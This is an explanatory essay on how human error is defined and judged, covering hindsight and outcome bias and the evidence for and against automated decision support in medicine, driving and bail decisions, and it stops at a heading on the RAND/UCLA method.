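# Human error, automated decision support, and who defines an appropriate decision

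## What counts as a human error?

Automated decision support is software that helps a person make decisions, such as what dose to prescribe, whether to release a defendant before trial, or how to respond to a cockpit alarm. Organisations often introduce it to reduce human error. A human error is an action or judgement that departs from some standard, so any claim that software reduces error depends on a standard that somebody has chosen. The standard may be a written rule, a colleague's opinion, what the person intended, or the outcome, and these often disagree. Much of the research on the subject comes from ergonomics (also called human factors), which studies how people work with equipment and within organisations, and from medicine, where doctors have long reviewed one another's cases after something went wrong.

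Decision support gives a person information, a warning or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Suppose a doctor enters a dose that is high for a patient with weak kidneys, and the hospital's prescribing program displays a warning. The doctor can lower the dose, or keep it if they judge that the patient's infection justifies the risk. In an automated decision, no person takes a meaningful part, as when a lender's website refuses a loan seconds after the applicant submits the form, before any employee has looked at it. With decision support, others can still compare the act of the person deciding with a standard. The human choices behind an automated decision come earlier, from the people who designed the system, set its thresholds and put it to use.

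### An act and a standard

Ergonomists have never agreed on one definition of human error, but most of their definitions share what Massaiu (2006), in *Human error and models of behaviour*, identifies as an event and a standard of correct performance. Massaiu calls error "the divergence of a fact from a standard". On this view, no action is an error in itself. Opening a valve may be correct one day and a serious mistake the next, because the state of the plant has changed and a different instruction applies.

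Massaiu separates several statements that people usually run together when they say that somebody erred. In his industrial example, saying that an operator opened valve X at a certain moment only describes what happened. We judge that the operator opened it wrongly by comparing the action with the standard, which requires the valve to be closed at that moment. Causes are a separate matter. Perhaps the operator was reaching for valve Y, the two switches are side by side, the lighting is poor and the panel gives no feedback. Responsibility is also separate, and here Massaiu assigns it to the design of the workplace. In his other example, a driver crosses a junction on a red light late at night. Rain, tiredness and a green light for left-turning traffic may all have contributed, but the driver still pays the fine. Both people departed from a clear standard, but that alone doesn't establish why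 it happened or who is responsible.

In most everyday cases, people readily agree that an operator made an error, such as acting too late or on the wrong object. Massaiu says that agreement is harder when instructions are vague, practices are informal, or operators deliberately depart from procedure. Deciding whether to operate on a frail patient is also a harder case, since competent surgeons can disagree about it without anyone having made a mistake.

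### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Safety specialists most often learn the classification of errors developed by the British psychologist James Reason. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason (2008) sorts errors by what the person intended. He does not count involuntary movements as errors, because the person did not intend to act. If the action did not follow the person's plan, the error was a slip (a failure of execution) or a lapse (a failure of memory). If the action went as planned but the plan could not reach its goal, the error was a mistake. A mistake is rule-based if the person misapplies a good rule or applies a bad one, and knowledge-based if the person faces an unfamiliar situation and does not know what it requires.

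In Reason's medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who does not adjust the dose because they do not know that kidney disease requires it has made a knowledge-based mistake. These errors need different remedies. Explaining how kidney disease affects the drug would help the junior doctor but not the nurse, who already knew the dose was due.

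The severity of an outcome is a poor guide to the kind of error behind it. Reason observes that switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, while the same sort of slip at the controls of a nuclear reactor can contribute to a catastrophe, as one did at Chernobyl in 1986. Managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume that a disaster must have come from a huge mistake. Errors also do not occur at random. British studies of trains that passed stop signals found that a small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the cases, which pointed to badly placed or hard-to-see signals more than to careless drivers.

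Violations complicate the scheme. In the simplest sense, a violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, with sabotage as the extreme case. But people also break rules because two rules conflict, because the rule does not fit the case, or because everyone at the site has worked that way for years. Massaiu distinguishes a rule from the objective it serves. A worker who prevents an accident by ignoring an inapplicable procedure has violated the rule but served its objective. An observer may also be unable to tell whether a worker defied a rule or never learned it.

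Reason's older working definition, from 1990, has a similar difficulty. It describes error as a planned sequence of activities that fails to achieve its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. Massaiu objects that the definition leaves open whose intention counts. If only the actor's intention counts, an act is a mistake only when the actor would recognise it as one, but most judgements of error at work do not depend on the actor's recognition. Employers, regulators and courts have their own intentions and expectations.

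### One act, several verdicts

In 1991, the psychologists John Senders and Neville Moray gave three tests for human error. They counted something as an error if the actor did not intend it, if it broke a set of rules or an outside observer did not want it, or if it took the task or system outside its acceptable limits. The same act can be an error by one test but not by another.

A doctor means to type 0.5 milligrams but types 5, and a pharmacist notices before the drug leaves the pharmacy. The doctor did not intend the entry and the prescribing rules forbid it, but the patient was never outside acceptable limits. In a second case, a nurse whose barcode scanner has failed gives the right drug to the right patient without scanning the wristband. She meant to do this and no harm followed, so it is an error only because it broke a rule. In a third, a doctor prescribes the recommended antibiotic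 at the recommended dose to a patient with no recorded allergy, and the patient has a severe reaction. The doctor acted as intended and followed every rule, but the treatment still went outside acceptable limits.

A hospital that counted errors by each test would get three different totals for the same ward in the same week, and new software could raise one total while lowering another. A program that blocks the release of a drug until someone scans the patient's wristband will reduce the number of broken rules, but it may or may not reduce harm. Researchers who evaluate such a program therefore have to choose a reference standard, the answer against which they judge each decision, before they can count errors.

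### An astronomer's assistant and a bomber's cockpit

*Perspectives on Human Error* opens with two old cases that show how a finding of error can go wrong. David Woods, an engineer who studies how people and machines work together, wrote it with Richard Cook, an anaesthetist.

In 1796 Nevil Maskelyne, the British Astronomer Royal, dismissed his assistant, David Kinnebrook, because Kinnebrook's observations did not match his own. The task was to judge when a star crossed a hairline in the telescope while listening to the beats of a pendulum clock. The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel later studied the episode and found wide differences between observers using the methods of the day. Dismissing Kinnebrook had not made the task any easier, and his successor would have had a discrepancy of his own. Astronomers made progress by redesigning their instruments and methods to depend less on that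 one judgement.

Maskelyne used his own reading as the standard, and Kinnebrook's counted as the error because he was the assistant. Nobody had an independent record of when the star crossed the line, so the gap between their readings could not show which man was wrong.

During the Second World War, American pilots kept crash-landing the Boeing B-17 bomber. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of some sixty years of research on human error, recounts how the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis examined the controls in 1942. The switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical, sat next to each other, and were used one after the other. In the busy minutes of landing, pilots were retracting the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. Chapanis fixed a small rubber wheel to one switch and a wedge to the other so that pilots could tell them apart by touch.

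Paul Fitts and Richard Jones extended this work in 1947, when investigators still attributed military crashes to pilot error. The investigators had reasoned that the aircraft was flyable, other pilots flew it safely, and the instruments showed the information the pilot needed. Fitts and Jones asked how pilots actually used those instruments. Practically all the pilots, whatever their experience or skill, reported sometimes making errors with the controls, and these errors followed regular patterns that matched features of the layout. Woods and Cook add that most of these errors never led to accidents, because pilots usually caught them in time and a crash generally required some other circumstance as well. According to Read and colleagues, the errors virtually disappeared once designers changed the controls.

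Nobody in the cockpit case disputed the standard. The wheels should have been down, and raising them was a slip. The investigators were wrong about the cause, and their remedy of finding better or more careful pilots would have left the identical switches in place. In Kinnebrook's case, the standard itself was doubtful. A claim of human error can be wrong about either the standard or the cause, and evidence that corrects one does not correct the other.

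### Judging a decision once the outcome is known

People usually look for errors after something bad has happened, and knowing the result changes what they see. In a 1975 study, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described historical and social events to his subjects, told some of them how an event had ended, and asked everyone to estimate how likely each possible ending had been. Those who knew the ending rated it as more probable than the others did, although he had asked them to answer as if they did not know. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was. In later experiments, which Woods and Cook review, people overestimated what others had known beforehand and misremembered what they themselves had expected. Warning them about the effect did not remove it.

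Outcome bias, a separate tendency, makes people judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly, even if everyone agrees on the odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) isolated this bias by telling their subjects the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop work because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated that decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when they read that the man survived and −0.05 when they read that he died. Across all the matched pairs, the gap averaged 0.70 points, though in 46% of the pairs a student gave both versions the same rating.

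The experiment had a small sample of twenty students. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated it as a preregistered study with 692 people recruited online and found the bias in the same direction.

Outcomes are still relevant to judging a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that someone judging a decision often does not know what the decision-maker knew, so a bad result is fair evidence that the decision-maker had reason to expect one. People can also use outcomes to learn the odds for next time. Outcome bias is counting the outcome against a decision when the person judging it already knows everything the decision-maker knew.

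The severity of a patient's injury can also influence how professionals judge the care that preceded it. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong, causing temporary or permanent injury. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They randomly divided the original and altered cases into two sets and sent them to 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study. Each reviewer rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, relying on a personal sense of reasonable and prudent practice. In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers rated the care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the proportion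 of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

Reviewers rated identical care differently, so an expert's after-the-fact opinion is an unreliable standard. We cannot determine from the study's design which ratings were right. The reviewers had no written criteria and may have relied on the outcome instead.

More recent work suggests that the effect is largest where the quality of care is open to argument. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) gave four cases to 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners and varied the ending at random. In a case of abdominal pain, 88% called the care adequate after a good outcome, 84% when they learned no outcome, and 44% after a bad one. The doctors also showed hindsight bias. Those who read the bad ending put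 its likelihood at 32%, compared with 15% among those who read no ending. Ratings of a headache case, in which the care was excellent, did not vary with the outcome. Knowing the outcome can also affect how trainees are assessed. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, a Dutch experiment, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners scored the same diagnostic decisions 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. A score of 5 or less meant insufficient performance.

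The effect of an incident's outcome on how people judge it depends on what they are asked. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) showed 212 people the findings of three fictitious hospital investigations and varied the harm to the patient. Ratings of staff responsibility rose modestly, from 2.99 out of 5 when there was little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. Participants also chose punitive recommendations more often after a death. Ratings of how avoidable the incident had been stayed at about 4 regardless of harm. The pattern was weaker among people with expertise in patient safety.

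Woods and Cook propose another way of judging an act, which they call local rationality. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people reason within limits. They notice only some of the available data, know only some of the relevant facts, recall only part of what they know, and pursue several goals that may conflict. An investigator who applies the idea asks whether the act made sense given what the person knew and wanted at the time. The B-17 pilot who pulled the wrong lever was trying to land safely and had good reason to believe he was holding the flap lever.

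Local rationality protects people from unfair blame and directs attention to the conditions that made a wrong act seem right, but it does not replace a standard for judging the act. The junior doctor who gave a full dose to a patient with kidney disease acted sensibly given what they knew, but the dose was still too high. Woods and Cook allow for this when they describe behaviour as rational from the person's own point of view "though possibly erroneous". To call it erroneous, somebody has to compare it with a standard outside that point of view.

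### The dispute over the term

Some safety researchers concluded from this evidence that "human error" is a judgement people make afterwards, not a kind of behaviour anyone can observe. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) argued that it is not a well-defined category of human performance, and that attributing an error to someone is "fundamentally a social and psychological process". Erik Hollnagel had questioned the existence of human error as early as 1983 and later denied it outright. Sidney Dekker, who co-wrote the second edition of *Behind Human Error*, holds that an error needs an explanation and cannot serve as one. That edition (Woods, Dekker and colleagues, 2017) calls the term inherently misleading.

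Critics of the label "human error" object on practical grounds that it ends inquiries too soon. Woods and Cook (1999), in *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure*, told a medical readership that investigators tend to stop when they reach the person nearest the accident who could have acted differently. Accidents in complex systems usually require several small failures at once, many of them present for years, and an inquiry that stops at the nurse or the pilot leaves the other failures uncorrected. Read and colleagues note that the label also blurs distinctions, because people use it for the cause of an accident, the act itself and the resulting harm. In their view, *To Err Is Human*, the 1999 American report that drew wide attention to patient safety, confused medical harm with medical error and so kept attention on individual staff.

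Read and colleagues also explain that findings of error cluster among front-line workers partly because their work has more written standards. Nurses, drivers and pilots work under detailed rules, which make departures easy to identify, while managers and designers have more freedom. Observers see a trade-off between competing demands when a manager leaves a post unfilled to stay within budget, but an error when a nurse on the understaffed ward skips a check to keep up, although she is making a similar trade-off.

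Others, including Massaiu, keep the term but try to use it more strictly. He accepts that it has long been used to blame people and that estimates of how many accidents it explains vary widely, but he thinks it remains useful if the analyst states the standard and separates causes from judgements. Engineers have used schemes like Reason's to learn from near misses and to design equipment that tolerates slips. Classifying an act as an unintended error rather than a violation can also spare someone unjust punishment.

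Some evidence also suggests that experts can recognise errors consistently. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthetists reviewed 48 reports of mishaps and agreed well beyond chance on whether human error was present. This suggests that the label is not arbitrary, but it is weaker evidence against bias, because reviewers who all know that a patient was harmed can share the same bias. Agreement beyond chance also leaves room for considerable disagreement.

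The critics have recognised a weakness in their own position, which is that blaming people higher in the organisation is open to the same biases as blaming the operator. Woods and colleagues begin the 1994 book with a parable in which an operator enters the wrong number and a machine blows up. Some enlightened people explain that the real failure lay with the managers and designers. The managers and designers protest that they followed the rules of their profession, had deadlines and budgets, and could not have known the consequences. A voice in the crowd reminds the enlightened people that they have the benefit of hindsight, and they have no answer.

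In 2021, Read and colleagues divided their profession into three camps. The first uses the term "human error" in good faith, because it believes people must talk about errors to learn from them. The second rejects the simple idea behind the term but uses it for convenience with outsiders. The third has abandoned the term as unclear and damaging. Read and colleagues sympathise with this camp and expect it to grow. They recommend neutral words such as "decision", "action" and "event", and an approach that treats accidents as failures of whole systems. They still accept that the concept is useful in psychology for describing behaviour that departs from what the person expected and intended, and they would keep some error-prediction methods for use in design.

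The idea has since gained support in medicine. Plaum and colleagues recommend that hospitals review cases whatever their outcome, since poor care followed by a lucky recovery otherwise goes unnoticed. But a reviewer who does not start from a bad result needs some other basis for calling care poor. Investigators also need one when they describe errors in terms of systems. Read and colleagues acknowledge that a system merely functions, and that people call the result a success or a failure according to their own purposes and expectations. An investigator who writes that a system failed has therefore judged it by a standard, and a hospital's managers, nurses and patients may each use a different one.

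## Why would automated decision support reduce human error?

People who promote decision support usually treat the standard for a correct decision as settled. They assume that the car should stay in its lane, the patient should get the right dose, and the defendant should come back to court. They then give one or more of four reasons to expect fewer errors. The best known, and the weakest, is that people cause most accidents. The others are that statistical rules predict better than experts, that people are inconsistent, and that machines do not tire or forget.

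### The claim that people cause 94% of crashes

For years American transport officials repeated that 94% of serious crashes are due to human error. If so, removing the driver would seem to prevent nearly all of them. The number comes from a survey by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whose researchers went to crash scenes between 2005 and 2007. The agency's fact sheet, *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), covers a weighted sample of 5,470 crashes. For each crash the researchers normally recorded one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2%, and to the road or weather in 2%, and could not tell in the other 2%.

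NHTSA states in the same fact sheet that a critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor an assignment of fault. The agency's earlier report to Congress, *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), explains that researchers treated each crash as a simplified chain of events and looked for the immediate reason at its end, which was often the last failure. In one example, a woman accelerated to pass a minivan in the rain, driving a pickup truck whose rear tyres had only 1/32 of an inch of tread left. The truck spun into a concrete barrier and then struck the minivan. The researchers listed the tyres and the wet road as associated factors, but they coded the critical reason as a decision error by the driver, who was going too fast for the conditions. In another example, a driver went past a stop sign that overgrown branches had completely hidden, and the researchers assigned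 the critical reason to the road. Since a driver usually does something between an earlier problem and the impact, a method that looks at the end of the chain will mostly select drivers.

The word "serious" is also misleading. A crash qualified for the survey if, among other conditions, an ambulance crew had set out for it and at least one light vehicle needed towing, so it could qualify without anyone being badly hurt. The survey did not cover crashes between midnight and 6 a.m. The researchers inspected mainly the outside of the vehicles, which can reveal a worn tyre but not most internal faults, and NHTSA cautions that the vehicle figures may be unrepresentative for that reason. A Maine resident nevertheless cited the 2% in testimony to the state legislature questioning the value of vehicle safety inspections, and attached the fact sheet.

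In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, called on the government to stop using the statistic. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, officials had changed the fact sheet's wording to "due to human error", often while promoting automated vehicles. Homendy objected that the number relieved everyone else, including the Department of Transportation, of responsibility for safer roads. NHTSA removed it from its materials within days, according to Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022). Read and colleagues report that people in other industries commonly attribute 50% to 90% of accidents to human failure, depending on the field, and use such figures to justify replacing staff with automation.

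Even a perfect count of drivers' errors could not show that a machine would make fewer. The survey covers only crashes, so it leaves out the times a driver braked for a child or steered around a fallen branch, which an automated car would also have to do. A fair comparison needs the crash rates of human-driven and automated cars on similar roads. Errors can also be eliminated without removing the person, as the redesigned switches on the B-17 showed.

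The survey gives some support to a more modest idea, that a timely warning could prevent a crash. NHTSA collected the data partly to help engineers design warning systems. Among the drivers to whom researchers assigned the critical reason, 41% had made a recognition error, such as not paying attention or not looking properly. Another 33% had made a decision error, such as misjudging a gap, and 11% a performance error, such as steering too sharply to recover. The final failure before a crash may be a good point to intervene even when the trouble began earlier. For example, about 11% of the vehicles had drifted out of their lane, the situation lane-departure warnings address.

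### Statistical rules and expert judgement

The case for statistical rules has better evidence, because researchers have compared people and rules on the same cases for about a century. The rule is often very simple, such as a weighted sum of a few facts about a person. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the earliest comparison to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. For each offender, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and number of previous offences, pointed towards success. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided.

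In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after interviewing each student and reading personality tests, aptitude scores and an eight-page form about the student's life. An equation with only two inputs, an aptitude test score and the student's high school record, predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did and men's grades better.

In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, Wittman made a scale out of 30 ratings from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations. Some of the ratings were highly interpretive. Among patients who later went into remission, the scale was correct for 90% and the hospital's psychiatrists for 52%. Among those who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. The scale still depended on the kind of observations that psychiatrists make every day, and replaced only the step in which they combined those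 observations into a forecast.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book, and in every one the statistical method equalled or beat the experts. Four decades later, he and William Grove reported on 136 studies of subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to parole violations and business bankruptcy. They counted one method as better only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. The rule did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the two were about equal in 64. The experts had more information than the rule in most of the studies, and their training and experience made little difference to the results. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average and did substantially better in 33% to 47%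 of studies, depending on the method of analysis.

So "match or beat" is a fair summary, and the two outcomes are about equally common. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count in favour of the rule because it usually costs less. Their argument is persuasive for sorting thousands of application forms, but less so when a doctor has to examine the patient anyway.

A more basic limit is that every study in this tradition needs an outcome to check its predictions against. Parole boards eventually learn who broke the terms of parole, but no comparable record shows whether a surgeon should have operated on a frail patient, since the patient's death or recovery doesn't show whether the risk was worth taking. In *Man and Machine*, a review of artificial intelligence in the criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) concentrate on predictions of reoffending and missed court dates for this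 reason, and point out that the right amount of damages in a lawsuit is much harder to measure.

Recent comparisons are also less one-sided than those Grove reviewed. In a 2018 online study, the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed 400 people short descriptions of real defendants and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that the participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, 65%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the participants did so well because they were told after each answer whether it was correct, feedback that judges do not get. In studies without that feedback, people were considerably less accurate. The review still describes the evidence from criminal justice as mixed, in experiments and in studies of real judges.

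### Bias and noise

One explanation for the success of crude rules is that they treat identical cases identically, while people do not. Statisticians divide the error in a set of judgements into bias, which is the average error, and noise, which is the unwanted scatter around that average. The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan write that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that the same judge treats cases differently from one day to the next.

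Both parts add to the total error in a simple way. Suppose several people estimate a quantity. The error of each estimate is the estimate minus the true value, and the bias is the mean of these errors. Each individual error then equals the bias plus a deviation from it. If we square that sum and average over all the estimates, we get the bias squared, the average squared deviation, and a cross term of twice the bias times the average deviation. Deviations from a mean always average to zero, so the cross term disappears. The average squared deviation is the square of the noise, which leaves:

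mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Say the true value is 100 and two judges answer 90 and 110. Their errors are −10 and +10, so their bias is 0 and their noise is 10, and the mean squared error is 0 + 100 = 100. A rule that always gives 108 has a bias of 8 and no noise, so its mean squared error is 64 + 0 = 64. By this measure the rule is better, even though the judges are right on average. It would be worse than the judges if its bias were above 10.

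The example also shows what the measure leaves out. The average of the two judges' answers is exactly 100, so an organisation that could afford to ask both would do better than the rule without buying any software. The measure also leaves out how errors are distributed among people. If the numbers are months in prison, the judges give one person ten months too few and another ten too many, while the rule gives everyone eight months too many. And because squaring treats an excess and a shortfall alike, the measure is a poor fit for drug doses if too much would kill the patient and too little would only delay recovery.

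An organisation can measure noise without knowing the correct answers. It gives the same cases to several employees, who work separately, and compares their answers. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this a noise audit and describe one at an insurance company in their book *Noise* (2021). Executives typically expected two underwriters who priced the same case to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. With differences that large, many of the quotes must have been far from the correct premium, whatever it was.

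Some courts assign cases to judges at random, which accidentally creates something close to a noise audit. With enough cases, each judge gets a similar mix, so large differences in their decisions must come from the judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme variation between judges under random assignment.

But scatter counts as noise only if it is unwanted, and some of it reflects disagreement about aims. A judge who jails more defendants prevents some crimes but also locks up more people who would have committed none. A lenient judge makes the opposite trade-off. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe that such differences can reflect a preference for one type of error over the other, without either judge reasoning badly. Software that made the two judges agree would reduce the scatter by imposing the preference of whoever chose the threshold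 for "high risk".

Variation in judges' decisions can also contain information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write a tool's prediction as f(X), where X is what the court has on record, such as age and previous convictions. They write a judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant information missing from the database, such as signs of remorse, and ε is irrelevant influences, such as the judge's fatigue. A rule removes ε, but it also removes U. Whether this improves decisions seems to depend on the judge. In a 2025 study of 62 judges that the review covers, Angelova and colleagues found that some judges did better than a risk tool's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release people with violent charges and aggravating circumstances. The unsuccessful judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. The sample is small, but the finding counts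 against the assumption that every departure from a rule is noise.

### A simulation of bail decisions

The most cited modern study supporting automated decision support uses bail to test prediction and consistency together. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether to jail the defendant or release them until trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on past cases to estimate the risk of releasing each defendant. The model was a sequence of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. They then simulated what would have happened if the courts had followed the model's predictions.

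The researchers could see how defendants behaved only if a judge had released them, a problem known as selective labels. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, they used the fact that similar defendants were assigned by chance to strict and lenient judges. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried several assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved.

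In one simulation, the model's choices reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the courts could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, but every category of crime fell, including violent crime.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges also released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so a high-risk person facing a minor charge often went free. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next most dangerous defendants. A second model, which the researchers trained only to imitate the judges' decisions, also reduced crime more than the judges did. Such a model keeps the judges' general approach but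 drops much of their variation from case to case, so this result is fairly direct evidence that noise made the judges less accurate.

One objection is that judges pursue aims the model leaves out. A judge might accept more missed court dates to prevent one violent assault, avoid widening racial disparities, or let a defendant keep a job. That judge could look like a poor forecaster while deciding exactly as intended. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem.

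Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated the objection. They chose bail partly because the law required the judges in their data to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, which excludes aims such as punishment. They also showed that the model could reduce violent crime and racial disparities at the same time as overall crime. The gains remained when they allowed for judges who cared about a defendant's employment or marital status. This answers the objection well for the aims they tested, but not for aims that nobody recorded. It is also a weaker answer outside bail, since judges who sentence offenders are supposed to consider punishment and deterrence.

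Later work has narrowed the claim. In a 2024 study summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting a model make the decisions where those mistakes occurred improved on the judges alone. Whether letting it make every decision was also an improvement depended on how one valued the competing aims. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac estimated in 2024 that if judges in Virginia had strictly followed a sentencing tool, they would have sent fewer people to prison, and reoffending would have risen slightly. The legislature had introduced the tool to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, so by the legislature's standard this would have been an improvement, though a judge who put public safety first could describe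 it as an increase in errors.

The tools courts use are also much simpler than the model in the simulation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real application of advanced machine learning to this kind of prediction, at the Pennsylvania parole board. One widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, adds up nine factors. In 2025 Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it produced more false alarms than unaided judges and was unnecessarily harsh in recommending cash bail, and a field trial found that it had no significant effect on judges' error rates. Kleinberg's figures are therefore estimates of what a good model could achieve if judges followed it, which is more than courts have gained so far.

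### Machines that do not tire or forget

The remaining argument is that a machine, unlike a person, performs the thousandth check of the day exactly as it performed the first. In the crash survey, NHTSA found that fatigued drivers were twice as likely as other drivers to make performance errors, and that falling asleep was the most common reason for failures in which the driver did nothing at all. The higher error rate may not be due to fatigue alone, since tired drivers may differ from rested ones in other ways.

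How much a tireless machine helps depends on whether it addresses the kind of error that people are making.

| Kind of support | Example | Errors it can catch | Errors it will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | An alert that a patient's next dose is due | Lapses of memory | A dose that was wrong to begin with |
| Check | A warning that a typed dose is above the usual maximum | Slips, and mistakes that cross a known limit | A wrong dose within the limit |
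| Ranking | A list of scans with the most suspicious first | Failures to notice an urgent case, and inconsistent priorities | An urgent case that the software places near the bottom |
| Recommendation | A suggested dose for a patient with weak kidneys | Mistakes from using the wrong rule or not knowing the right one | A case where an unrecorded fact makes the suggestion wrong |

The junior doctor who did not adjust a dose for kidney disease needed a recommendation, or a check that took kidney function into account. A check on the maximum dose would probably stop a physician who typed 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. It would not stop one who typed 0.6, but that slip is less likely to do harm. None of the four does much to stop people from deliberately breaking a rule. Software that will not release a drug until the patient's wristband is scanned can enforce the scanning rule, but it also blocks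 a nurse whose scanner has failed.

But decision support leaves a person in charge, and that person still gets tired and distracted. Some systems make this worse. Ford's BlueCruise steers and controls speed on some roads while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but the driver has to keep watching. In 2024, Ford cars using it hit stopped vehicles in Texas and Pennsylvania, killing three people. The NTSB found in March 2026 that overreliance on the automation had contributed to both crashes. At the hearing, Homendy said that drivers using such systems are much more likely than others to look at their phones or the car's entertainment screen (Spotlight PA, 2026). She called the systems "convenience features rather than safety enhancements". Ford and other carmakers emphasise that they never designed them to replace the driver. Two crashes are too few to show whether hands-free driving is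 more dangerous overall, and better evidence may be slow to arrive because, as the NTSB also found, no federal rule requires these systems to record data in a crash.

An automated system also repeats its designers' mistakes consistently. If a dose limit is outdated, a prescribing program will apply it to every patient until somebody changes it, whereas even a tired pharmacist may notice that something looks odd or ask a colleague.

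## How is an appropriate decision written down for a system?

Somebody chose that outdated dose limit and entered it into the prescribing program. Every decision support system needs a standard of appropriateness, a rule or judgement that settles which decision is right in a given case. Developers can take it from a published guideline, an expert panel, records of past decisions, records of what happened afterwards, or written instructions to a language model. Their choice determines what the system treats as an error. Suppose a clinician prescribes an antibiotic to an adult with a cough:

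| Source of the standard | What the system contains | When the prescription counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | A rule listing the signs that justify an antibiotic | The patient's record does not show those signs |
| Expert panel | A rating for each type of patient | The panel rated antibiotics as inappropriate for this type |
| Past decisions | A model of what clinicians usually did | Most clinicians did not prescribe one to similar patients |
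| Outcomes | A model of what happened to earlier patients | The model predicts that this patient will recover without one |
| Written instructions | A text that a language model applies to the clinician's notes | The language model finds that the notes do not support it |

All five systems could work exactly as their designers intended and still disagree about the prescription.

### Rules from guidelines

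A guideline is a set of recommendations, usually from a medical society or a government, on how to treat a condition. Programmers have to turn it into conditions a computer can check, but its wording is often too vague for that. If a guideline recommends a lower dose for patients with poor kidney function, a programmer still needs to know which blood test to use, what result counts as poor, how far to lower the dose, and what to do if the last test is a year old. Where the guideline gives no answer, the people building the software choose one, and their choice becomes part of the standard.

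Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built rules of this kind into its electronic records in 2019 and 2020. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes them as decision trees that displayed reminders for some common conditions. Within 12 months, adherence to guidelines at Penda rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, though the clinics were making other efforts to improve care at the same time, so the rules may not explain the whole rise. Staff still had serious difficulty taking histories, reaching diagnoses and managing patients, and the rules could not cover the variety of problems they saw in a day. A clinic can score over 90% for following particular guidelines and still make many errors that those guidelines do not address.

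Guidelines also lack evidence for some decisions. A randomised trial may show that an operation helps patients on average without showing whether it helps a 78-year-old with two other diseases. For many procedures no good trial exists, and doctors still have to decide whether to perform them.

### The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method

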